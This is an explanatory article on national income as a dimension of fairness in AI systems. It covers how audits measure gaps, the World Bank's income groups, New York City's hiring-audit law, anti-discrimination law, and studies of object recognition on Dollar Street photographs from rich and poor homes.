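# National income as a dimension of fairness in AI systems

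## What it means to compare AI systems by the wealth of countries

National income becomes a matter of fairness in artificial intelligence (AI) when a system works better for rich countries than for poor ones, or describes them more kindly. In *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025), Mahbub, Islam and colleagues gave Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, since superseded by newer models, the same chart of a gently falling unemployment rate under two country names. The model's summary praised the fall and the government when the chart was labelled Australia, but when it was labelled South Sudan, the summary focused on the small ups and downs and called them "alarming".

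Gemini-1.5-Flash is a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text. It can describe a photograph or chart, or answer a question about it, in words. A large language model is an AI system that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it produces language by making that prediction repeatedly. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use models of this kind, though many current ones also take images.

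### Audits, and how to state a gap

A fairness audit compares how an AI system treats or serves different groups and reports the gaps. The auditor chooses the groups, gives the system comparable tasks for each, scores the output and compares the results. Most audits group people by protected attributes, which are traits, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination in certain decisions. National income fits this approach less neatly because it describes a country, not a person, but auditors can calculate the gaps in the same way for any grouping.

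Auditors usually state a gap in one of three ways. They subtract one group's error rate from the other's, or divide one by the other, or ignore the comparison and report only the error rate of the worst-off group. The choice matters more than it may seem to. Here are three invented systems, each answering questions about poor and rich countries:

| System | Errors, poor countries | Errors, rich countries | Difference | Ratio | Worst-off group |
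|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 | 20% |
| B | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.0 | 6% |
| C | 24% | 24% | 0 points | 1.0 | 24% |

B is fairer than A when measured by the difference in error rates, but less fair when measured by the ratio, because its error rate on questions about poor countries is three times its rate on other questions, compared with twice for A. C has no gap by either measure, yet it has the highest error rates of the three for both groups of questions. Comparing the systems by the error rate of their worst-off group avoids the absurdity of ranking C first, and ranks B first instead. However, this measure ignores inequality, so a system with 6% errors on both groups would score the same as B despite having no gap.

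Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts right or wrong answers. If the auditor counts right answers instead of wrong ones, system A scores 90% against 80%, a ratio of about 1.13, and system B scores 98% against 94%, a ratio of about 1.04. B now looks more equal than A on the same data. The differences stay at 10 and 4 points either way. A gap reported without the underlying rates is therefore hard to interpret, and a ratio reported without them is nearly useless.

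### The World Bank's income groups

With more than two groups, the size of the gap also depends on where the auditor draws the lines between them. Researchers who sort countries by wealth commonly use the World Bank's lines. Every 1 July the Bank places countries in four income groups by gross national income per person, which is everything a country's residents earn, at home or abroad, divided by the population. The Bank converts this figure to US dollars with its Atlas method, which averages exchange rates over three years so that a sudden fall in a currency does not immediately make a country look poor.

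The thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) and apply until the end of June 2027. The other columns come from World Report Now's *Regions and income groups*, which republishes World Bank statistics.

| Income group | Income per person in 2025 | Countries | Population | Share of people online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | 25 | 767 million | 23.4% |
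| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | 47 | 2.9 billion | 62.9% |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | 59 | 3.1 billion | 88.8% |
| High | more than $14,375 | 86 | 1.4 billion | 94.2% |

The counts add up to 217, but the World Bank's release, *Who moves up and why?* (2026), covers 218. The missing country is probably in the high-income group, because the Bank's previous list had 87 countries in that group and none of the moves announced in July 2026 was into or out of it. The Bank uses "country" for any territory that reports separate statistics, so Gibraltar and the Isle of Man count as high-income countries alongside the United States. Similarly, India shares the lower-middle group with Kiribati. An audit that gives every country the same weight therefore measures something quite different from one that weights them by population.

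Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* explains that the Bank set the lines between income groups in the late 1980s. The lowest marked the income below which a country could get cheap loans, and the Bank chose the other two by looking at how incomes were spread at the time. Since then it has adjusted the lines for inflation and little else. Living standards do not change abruptly at a line such as $4,636. The method also ignores price differences between countries, so it does not measure what a given income will buy at home.

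Countries cross these lines fairly often, and sometimes for reasons that have little to do with getting richer. In July 2026, Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo moved from low to lower-middle. Viet Nam's economy had grown fast through exports, while Jordan's statisticians had revised the national accounts and found an economy nearly 10% larger than they had thought. The deciding factor for Togo was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raises income per head even if total income doesn't change. A year earlier, Namibia had dropped a group after its population estimate was revised upward by 13.8%, as Shipena reported in *World Bank downgrades only Namibia in latest global review*. The Philippines had missed the upper-middle line that year by $26 a person, according to the Manila Bulletin's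 *Vietnam overtakes Philippines in national income per capita* (2025).

A country can also go unclassified. The World Bank listed Venezuela as upper-middle-income until it lacked the data to classify it, then left it unclassified for several years. Venezuela returned to the list in July 2026 as a lower-middle-income country, as El Carabobeño's *Venezuela reaparece en el Banco Mundial como país de ingreso medio bajo* (2026) noted. An audit that sorted countries by the Bank's list during the gap had no income group for Venezuela.

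An audit can therefore find a different gap between income groups even if neither the AI system nor life in the countries concerned has changed. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) sorts a set of geography questions by the World Bank's income list for the year to June 2026. It covers all 25 countries listed as low-income, so Togo must be among them. Re-sorting the questions by the current list would move every wrong answer about Togo to a different income group.

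Mahbub and colleagues merged the two middle groups because countries move between them so often. This removes one troublesome border, but the merged group runs from $1,176 to $14,375 in income per person, a twelvefold range, and holds about six billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. An auditor could instead drop the groups and plot each country's score against its income per person, which avoids the borders but is harder to report in a sentence. The year of the list belongs in the write-up whichever method the auditor chooses.

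### The country asked about, the country of the user, and the household

"The model does worse for poor countries" can mean at least three things, and studies that sound alike often test different ones.

The subject country is the country that a question, image or text is about. The user country is the country where the person using the system lives. If a model has its facts about South Sudan wrong, someone in Canada who asks about South Sudan gets a wrong answer, while a student in South Sudan who wants help with calculus may notice nothing. A subscription priced in dollars is harder to afford for a user in Niger than for one in Norway, whichever country the question is about, so an experiment that changes only the country named in the question cannot detect this difference.

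The two groups overlap less than one might expect. By World Report Now's figures, about 180 million people are online in low-income countries, compared with about 1.3 billion in high-income countries. Much of what AI systems write about low-income countries is probably read elsewhere.

In MultiGlobeQA, Böckling and colleagues asked the same questions in 17 languages. The models they tested did worse on places in low-income countries, but the language of the question made little difference. This is substantial evidence about how models handle poor countries as subjects, but weak evidence about how well they serve users there. Language is only a proxy for the user's country (a measured trait that stands in for another correlated with it), and here it is a poor one. A question in Portuguese could come from Lisbon or Maputo, and none of the 17 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa, where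 most low-income countries are.

National income differs from household income because it is an average. Our World in Data notes that many of the world's poorest people live in countries labelled "middle-income", while a high-income country may have many residents in poverty. A prosperous family in Kampala may live more like one in Madrid than like its neighbours across town. Inferring facts about individuals from the averages of their groups is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

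A gap between countries does not show whether an AI system serves poorer people worse than richer people in the same country. Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot gives worse help to users in low-income countries. The chatbot may serve poor people badly everywhere, because they write in a way that its training text seldom contains, and low-income countries have more poor people. Or it may serve everyone in those countries badly, including the rich, because it is weak in the local language. The two cases could produce identical country averages but would need different remedies, and only a comparison of richer and poorer households within the same country can tell them apart. Likewise, a gap between rich and poor households within one country does not establish that the chatbot will do worse on average in a poorer country.

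### Kinds of harm

The simplest harm is that a system makes more errors for one group than for another. To measure this, an auditor needs ground truth, the independently known correct answers. MultiGlobeQA asks 46,060 questions about distances, borders, directions and similar facts in 201 countries and territories, and a program computes each answer from geographic databases. Surprisingly, the gap between richer and poorer regions widened when the researchers gave the models the relevant facts. Missing knowledge about poor places therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since the models also used the facts about those places less effectively once they had them.

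Even with ground truth, a raw gap between income groups can mislead. In MultiGlobeQA, about 30% of the questions on high-income countries concern thinly populated areas, compared with 6% of those on low-income countries. If rural questions are harder or easier than urban ones, the two totals are not quite comparable. MultiGlobeQA also sorts its questions by population density, so readers can compare income groups across areas of similar density.

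Demeaning description is harder to identify because there is no correct tone to check an output against. A bleak sentence about a poor country may be true, and a model doesn't demean anyone by reporting low life expectancy where it is low. So researchers often rely on a swap test, which changes only one detail of the input, such as the country's name, and compares the outputs. The unemployment chart is convincing because the data were the same and only the name could have made the difference. This kind of description harms the people described by worsening how others see them, even if they have never used the system.

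The third harm is unequal treatment in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a visa. For example, a bank might use a model to screen two loan applicants with the same salary, debts and repayment record but different nationalities. If the model recommends approving one and refusing the other, it has done harm even if it said nothing false or unkind. The applicant is usually not the model's user, which in this case is the bank. A swap test works here too, but it compares decisions instead of tone.

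Evidence of one harm is weak evidence of another. A developer could train a model to describe every country warmly, and it might still get the locations of their towns wrong and reject their emigrants' loan applications. Different harms can also require different ways of stating a gap. Error rates and refusal rates have a true zero, so a report can say that one country's rate is twice another's. If the tone of texts is rated from 1 to 10, a report can say that one country's texts score two points lower on average, but a ratio of the scores has no clear meaning, because a text rated 8 is not twice as positive as one rated 4.

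## Which groups fairness audits examine, and why

The best-documented fairness audits of AI systems are the ones that a New York City law requires employers to publish. The law requires auditors to compare sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these, but not nationalities, countries of birth or incomes. Much fairness research has a similar focus, although no law requires it.

### How New York City's law works

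New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, sorts or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer relies on it heavily. Since July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

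The city took its groups from a form that larger US employers file each year with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. The form counts staff by two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories. A full audit reports a figure for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each of the 14 combinations of the two, for a total of 23.

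For each group, the auditor first calculates the selection rate, which is the share of the group's candidates whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 candidates, from which these rows come:

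| Group | Candidates | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

US federal agencies have long compared such ratios with a benchmark of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts the group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. The benchmark is a rule of thumb, so a ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination and a higher one doesn't rule it out. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but doesn't adopt the benchmark, so the law itself would let them keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5.

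Native American women are the only group in the city's example with a ratio below 0.8, and the data includes just 17 of them. If the tool had selected eight instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor could also have left their ratio out, because the city lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Excluding small groups avoids flagging a disparity because of one person's result, but it hides what happens to those groups.

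An audit by nationality would run into this problem for most nationalities, since each would account for less than 2% of a typical employer's applicants. Using the World Bank's income groups instead would help, because there are only four. The formula for the impact ratio is not limited to sex and race.

### What the published audits showed

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

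The resulting 5% is not a compliance rate, although others have quoted it as one. The law leaves employers to judge whether their software falls within its scope, and an employer that uses no such software has nothing to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and an outsider can't tell which of them, if any, were wrong.

The audits that Wright and colleagues did find reported few bad results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers have a good reason to withhold such results, which could attract a lawsuit or an EEOC investigation. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

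In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with Wright and colleagues' figures, which imply that 2.3% of individual ratios fall below 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If each of an audit's 23 ratios independently had a 2.3% chance of being that low, about 42% of audits would still contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

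Missing data make even these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, though they acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

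City officials did little to check the audits. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies. When the Comptroller's staff tested how the city's hotline handled complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached the responsible department.

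The most relevant finding for national income is that nearly every audit in Gerchick and colleagues' collection covered exactly the groups that the law requires. Employers have little reason to pay for more than the 23 required ratios, especially if a low figure could be used against them in court. They will therefore probably not examine a group that the legislature leaves off the list.

### What an audit of Barcelona's employment agency found

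Even for the groups on the list, a single overall ratio can mislead. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists by hand. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, well above the benchmark.

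Despite this near-parity, Galdón-Clavell found five disparities. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786, while there was no gap for lower-paid jobs. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs, while women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. In 15 of 20 sectors, it matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than the vacancies it matched to men. The records included no candidates aged 55 and over, though they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

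The last of these is the least certain, because whoever prepared the dataset may have removed older people from it. The other four come from large samples, but the records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so they can't establish that the agency treated equally qualified people differently. They also can't show whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates produced the gaps.

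Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-type audit would have cleared the agency. That is probably right for hiring over the whole period, but not for every year. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women. The impact ratio for shortlisting that year must have been around 0.7, which an auditor who measured shortlisting would have had to report. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points.

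The audit also compared candidates by origin, and these gaps were larger than any between men and women. The agency shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of candidates from other European Union (EU) countries and 6.48% of candidates from outside the EU, which gives the latter two groups impact ratios of 0.57 and 0.63 relative to Spanish candidates. At the next stage, when staff forwarded candidates to employers, the ratios fell to 0.39 and 0.15.

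Galdón-Clavell treats these results as tentative, partly because the data do not show who spoke good Spanish or Catalan or had qualifications that Spain recognises. The paper also gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077%. Even one person forwarded out of 242 would be 0.41%, so the 242 must count something other than the records behind that rate.

These figures show little about national income. The category "outside the EU" includes both Switzerland and Senegal, and at the shortlisting stage candidates from other EU countries, which are mostly rich, did slightly worse than those from outside the EU. An auditor would have to sort the same records by their country's income group to find out whether candidates from poorer countries fared worse.

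### The groups that researchers study

Audits of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, show what researchers choose to examine when no law constrains them. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) surveyed work published in English from 2022 to 2025. They found that automated audits concentrate on gender and on race or skin tone, and that audits of combined attributes usually cover only these two. Socioeconomic status appears mainly in studies that ask people for their reactions to the pictures. The survey gives no count of papers by attribute, so it does not show by how much gender and race dominate.

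Writers on fairness sometimes list disability alongside gender and race as a standard category, but the survey does not suggest that researchers examine it as often. Smith and colleagues mention it when describing the studies of people's reactions and a few automated audits.

Exact counts are available for the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022 and which AI companies have widely used. Each question follows a short passage about two people who differ in some attribute, such as a rich person and a poor one. For half the questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer. The model should then reply that it cannot tell, and choosing the person who fits a stereotype counts as bias. For the other half, the passage gives the answer, and the benchmark tests whether a stereotype leads the model away from it.

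Of the 58,492 questions in BBQ, 34,000 involve race, alone or combined with gender or socioeconomic status, compared with 3,080 about nationality and 1,556 about disability. Socioeconomic status is covered by 6,864 questions on its own and 11,160 in combination with race.

An average over all the questions therefore reveals almost nothing about nationality, because a model could get every nationality question wrong and lose only about five percentage points. Companies still tend to report totals. OpenAI (for o1, in 2024) and Anthropic (for Claude Opus 4, in 2025) gave overall BBQ results with no separate figure for nationality or socioeconomic status in their system cards, which describe their tests of a new model.

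BBQ's nationality questions test stereotypes familiar in the United States, and its socioeconomic questions compare rich and poor individuals. Separate figures for the two categories would help only a little, because a model could answer all of these questions correctly and still be less accurate about South Sudan than about Australia.

The people in fairness studies also come from a narrow range of countries. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri et al., 2023) analysed 128 papers from the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness that used human participants or data about people whose country was clear. In 84% of the papers, all the people were from Western countries, and in 63% they were all from the United States.

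Audits that examine other groups also find differences in treatment. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to explain mathematics and science problems to fictional Indian and American students. In both countries, every model gave simpler explanations to students from low-income families than to students from high-income families. Explanations for the most and least privileged profiles differed by up to 2.55 school grades in reading difficulty. In India, the largest effect came from whether a student had been taught in English or in a regional language such as Hindi, a category that audits designed for the United States do not include.

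The study provides evidence about household income, not national income. Its Indian and American profiles also differ in much more than country, so it doesn't test the effect of changing only the country. A simpler explanation isn't always worse, but the models had no information about what these students knew that could have justified the difference. The four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, are well behind the best current ones.

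### Why audits focus on sex and race

Auditors may choose which groups to examine by following the law. They clearly do in New York, where the city copied its list of groups from an EEOC reporting form. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but the form leaves out religion and national origin. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws extend audits to attributes such as disability, pregnancy and age, and suggest looking for further ones in existing civil rights laws. Even critics of the list would mostly add other protected attributes, which would still leave out the wealth of a person's country.

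Lists of legally protected groups explain less well which groups researchers examine. No law specifies which groups to look for in computer-generated pictures, and anti-discrimination laws commonly cover religion, which these audits seldom examine. The settings that researchers choose may matter as much. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, a 2026 paper on everyday uses of language models, gives hiring and child protection as examples of the decisions that prominent audits have examined. Legal categories are an obvious choice for these decisions, which concern individuals and usually fall within one country, but a less obvious one for questions about countries themselves, such as the population of Niger.

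Another explanation is that auditors study the groups for which they have labels. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, notes that most auditing institutions have incomplete demographic records, because they never collected the data, people declined to provide it, or the records were inconsistent. This limits audits, but it doesn't favour sex and race in particular. In Barcelona, 24.0% of the records lacked the candidate's gender, while only 14.5% lacked the country of origin.

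Tomar's own experiments use US census data and compare people by race and sex, although the same data record where each person was born. The Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers have used for decades, also records native country. About nine in ten people in it were born in the United States, so few come from any other country, but a researcher could still have grouped them.

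The explanation does not hold when a question is about a country, because no one has to disclose anything. The auditor writes the country's name into the prompt and can look up its income group for free on the World Bank's list.

The example set by early studies may have mattered more. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is probably the best-known fairness audit. It tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The worst system was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

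Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset covered three poorer countries and three of the richest in the world. They chose the countries only to get a wide range of skin tones, and reported their main results by skin tone and sex. Their data could hardly have shown whether national income mattered, since skin tone and national wealth varied together across the six countries. The people in the dataset were also members of parliament, who are a poor guide to how most people in their countries live. When Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African members alone, the systems still did worse on darker faces, so the gap between skin tones was not merely a gap between countries.

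Later researchers closely followed the design of *Gender Shades*, which sorted faces by two sexes and a six-point scale of skin tone. Smith and colleagues report that automated audits of image generators typically use the same categories. The scale comes from dermatology and is much older than *Gender Shades*, so its use in later audits doesn't prove that *Gender Shades* influenced them. But researchers who measure progress by repeating well-known tests will tend to keep the categories those tests use.

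A study whose participants all live in the United States can compare men with women or Black people with white people, but it cannot detect a gap between users in rich and poor countries, because everyone in it lives in a high-income country. Septiandri and colleagues counted 63% of the papers they examined as having only US participants. Americans are also often said to study race because it is so prominent in American life, which is plausible but hard to test.

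The samples explain much of why audits neglect user countries. They don't explain why audits neglect subject countries, which a researcher in California can study as easily as one in Kampala. Habit and the lack of any regulator asking for something else seem the most likely reasons for that.

### Poverty and nationality in anti-discrimination law

Human rights treaties mention wealth. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include "national or social origin", "property" and "birth", and the two main United Nations (UN) covenants of 1966 have similar wording. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists social origin and property. In 2009 the UN committee that oversees the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights stated that the Covenant prohibits discrimination based on a person's economic and social situation.

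These texts bind governments, and in practice they have given poor people limited help. In 2022 Olivier De Schutter, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, called on countries to ban discrimination based on socioeconomic disadvantage in their own laws. This would have been unnecessary if the existing bans on discrimination by "social origin" and "property" already protected poor people well enough.

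Some jurisdictions restrict discrimination against poor people. Since 2016, France has forbidden discrimination against people who are particularly vulnerable because of their economic situation, if that situation is apparent or known to the person who discriminates. Quebec's human rights charter covers "social condition". In South Africa, a court ruled in 2018 that discrimination on grounds of poverty can be unlawful, in a case about how the police distributed officers between richer and poorer districts. These protections apply to people who are poor themselves. If a French employer's software rejected a prosperous engineer from Mali for being Malian, the engineer could not use the French provision, though other grounds might apply.

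In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), by contrast, families from a poor district challenged Texas's system of funding schools partly from local property taxes, which left poor districts with less money. The United States Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to treat wealth as a suspect class. Judges must review a law more strictly when it discriminates by a suspect class, such as race. Because wealth is not one, governments in the United States usually need only a rational reason for a law that disadvantages the poor. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not bind private AI companies in any case.

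Nationality has a different legal history. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing*, another San Antonio case from the same year, a clothing company had refused to hire a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas because she was not a US citizen. The Supreme Court decided that "national origin" in Title VII means the country where a person was born or their ancestors came from, not their citizenship. Under that provision, an employer may therefore be liable for rejecting people because they were born in Mexico, but not for rejecting them because they are Mexican citizens, unless the citizenship rule is a way of excluding people by origin.

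European laws differ on whether they protect people from discrimination based on nationality. The EU's directive on racial equality expressly excludes different treatment based on nationality. Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race and applies to private employers and lenders. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1996 that governments need very weighty reasons to treat people differently solely because of their nationality.

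The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination bans discrimination based on "national or ethnic origin". In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the International Court of Justice ruled by eleven votes to six that this ban doesn't cover current nationality. Qatar had argued that the United Arab Emirates breached the Convention in 2017, when it ordered Qataris to leave within 14 days during a political dispute. The Court reasoned that a person has a national origin from birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that a state grants and that can change during a person's life.

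Qatar had also argued that the measures were indirect discrimination because they mainly affected people of Qatari descent. The Court rejected this too, holding that this side effect did not make a rule about current nationality racial discrimination. The UN committee that monitors the Convention had taken a broader view of its own powers two years earlier, so the argument persists. The Court decided only that it had no power to hear the case under this treaty, and did not rule on whether the expulsions were otherwise lawful.

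People whom an AI system treats worse because their country is poor can sometimes bring a discrimination claim. Whether they can depends on which country's law applies and what the system used to tell people apart. Suppose a company's software marks down job applicants from countries with low national income. In Britain, a rejected applicant from Niger could claim race discrimination, because the software is sorting people by nationality or national origin. In the United States, the claim would be much stronger if the software used the applicant's birthplace than if it used citizenship. In both countries, the claim would depend on the law's protection of nationality or national origin, because national income is not itself a protected attribute.

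A student in Niger who gets worse answers from a chatbot than a student in Norway has much less legal protection to rely on. Nobody has refused the student anything because of nationality, and a Norwegian living in Niger might get the same poor answers. Laws can in principle cover where people live. Since 2018, the EU has restricted how sellers may treat customers differently according to their nationality or place of residence, but that regulation covers customers within the EU's market, so it doesn't protect the student in Niger.

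The law offers the least protection when a country is only the subject of a model's output. Anti-discrimination law generally requires an applicant or customer who can challenge a refusal, and there is no such person if a model describes South Sudan more negatively than Australia on the same data.

These gaps in the law may become gaps in future audits. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring, to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. According to Galdón-Clavell, the deadline for complying with the rules on high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. A developer could reasonably read the duty to examine data as covering sex, ethnic origin and disability, and perhaps social origin, without checking how well the system works for people from low-income countries.

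## Recognising household objects in rich and poor homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects, such as beds, stoves, toothbrushes and soap, from homes around the world. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, created it to show how people live at different levels of income. Each photograph is labelled with the object, the country and the household's monthly income, so researchers can use the collection to check whether image-recognition systems work as well in poor homes as in rich ones.

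Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, describe a release of 38,479 photographs from 63 countries under 291 labels. "Income" is the household's self-reported yearly consumption, adjusted for the number of adults and children and divided by twelve. It ranges from about $27 to $19,671 a month. Unlike the World Bank's income groups, these figures account for price differences between countries. Coverage is very uneven. India supplies 4,704 photographs, while Canada supplies 45, all from a single home.

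### Six systems tested in 2019

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, as they stood in February 2019. They also tested one research model trained only on public data. They used photographs from an earlier release of Dollar Street, covering 264 homes in 54 countries. After they dropped labels too abstract to test, such as "most loved item", 20,455 photographs under 117 labels remained.

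Each system returned a ranked list of names for what it detected in a photograph. A human judge looked at the photograph, its label and the system's top five names, and marked the answer correct if any of the five matched the label. All the judges lived in the United States, but DeVries and colleagues thought this made very little difference.

Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500. (The paper's introduction reports a lower error rate for the poorest homes, which must be a slip, since all the paper's results show the opposite.) Accuracy by country ranged from roughly 60% to 90%. The systems were 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso, though the results section of DeVries and colleagues' workshop version gives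 the 15-point gap for Amazon's service alone.

The gap was much larger than average for some objects. For the 20 labels with the largest gaps, accuracy was about 22 to 38 points higher in the highest income band than in the lowest. Living rooms and beds had the largest gaps of all, and the 20 also include stoves, refrigerators, toilets and shampoo.

All six systems mistook soap for food in a photo from a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. Microsoft's five answers were food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich, and Amazon's included burger. Only IBM's service and the research model named a soap dispenser in a photo from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month. The other four came closer than they had with the Nepalese soap, because they recognised a bathroom or something in one. Microsoft's answers, for example, were toilet, design, art and sink. Surroundings such as a bathroom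 may help a system identify an object, and poor homes often lack them. DeVries and colleagues give the example of toothbrushes in homes that have no bathroom.

### Where the training photographs come from

A recognition system learns what soap looks like from labelled photographs, and few of those come from poor countries. DeVries and colleagues mapped three widely used collections with location data from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia were heavily under-represented relative to their populations. Nwatu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60% of the data. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), which uses captions to work out the origins of training images, lists several papers that found the same imbalance in popular collections.

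The search terms add to the problem because researchers usually built these collections by searching the web for English words, which missed photographs tagged only in Hindi. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures. They didn't measure how much location or language contributes to the accuracy gap, so both remain plausible causes.

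### What the difficult photographs have in common

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) looked for the visual differences behind the failures. For each label, they chose as typical examples the three photographs that a standard model had classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators then compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with these examples and marked which of 16 factors, such as colour, pose, background or texture, set each photograph apart.

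The main system in the study was CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its top-five accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones, and models with quite different designs showed similar drops. To link the drop to the factors, Gustafson and colleagues calculated an error ratio for each:

error ratio = (factor's share among misclassified photographs − factor's share overall) ÷ factor's share overall

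A ratio of 0 means that the factor is no more common among errors than elsewhere, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. For low-income homes, texture had the highest ratio, at 1.7, followed by occlusion (something partly hides the object) at 1.2 and darker lighting at 0.9. For high-income homes, the highest ratio was 2.8, for objects that looked small.

Texture cannot be the main explanation, though. Annotators ticked it for 10.2% of the low-income photographs and 2.0% of the high-income ones. Even if texture alone had caused CLIP to misread all of those low-income photographs, this would account for less than half of the drop. The method is also partly circular, because the "typical" photographs were the ones that an existing model already recognised most easily.

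In one experiment, Gustafson and colleagues went beyond correlation by comparing an ordinary model with one trained to rely less on texture. Accuracy on low-income photographs marked for texture rose from 25.2% to 29.3%, but most of the errors remained. They also ruled out two more mundane explanations, since neither image resolution nor the number of training photographs per object had more than a weak correlation with accuracy.

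### When the label is the problem

All these results take Dollar Street's labels as ground truth, but in poor homes the labels tend to record what an object is used for rather than what it is. A pot that keeps food cool may be labelled "refrigerator". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of charcoal from a home in Togo labelled "stove/hob", and another from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" because the family cleans its teeth with it. A system that answers "charcoal" is marked wrong even though it has identified the object correctly.

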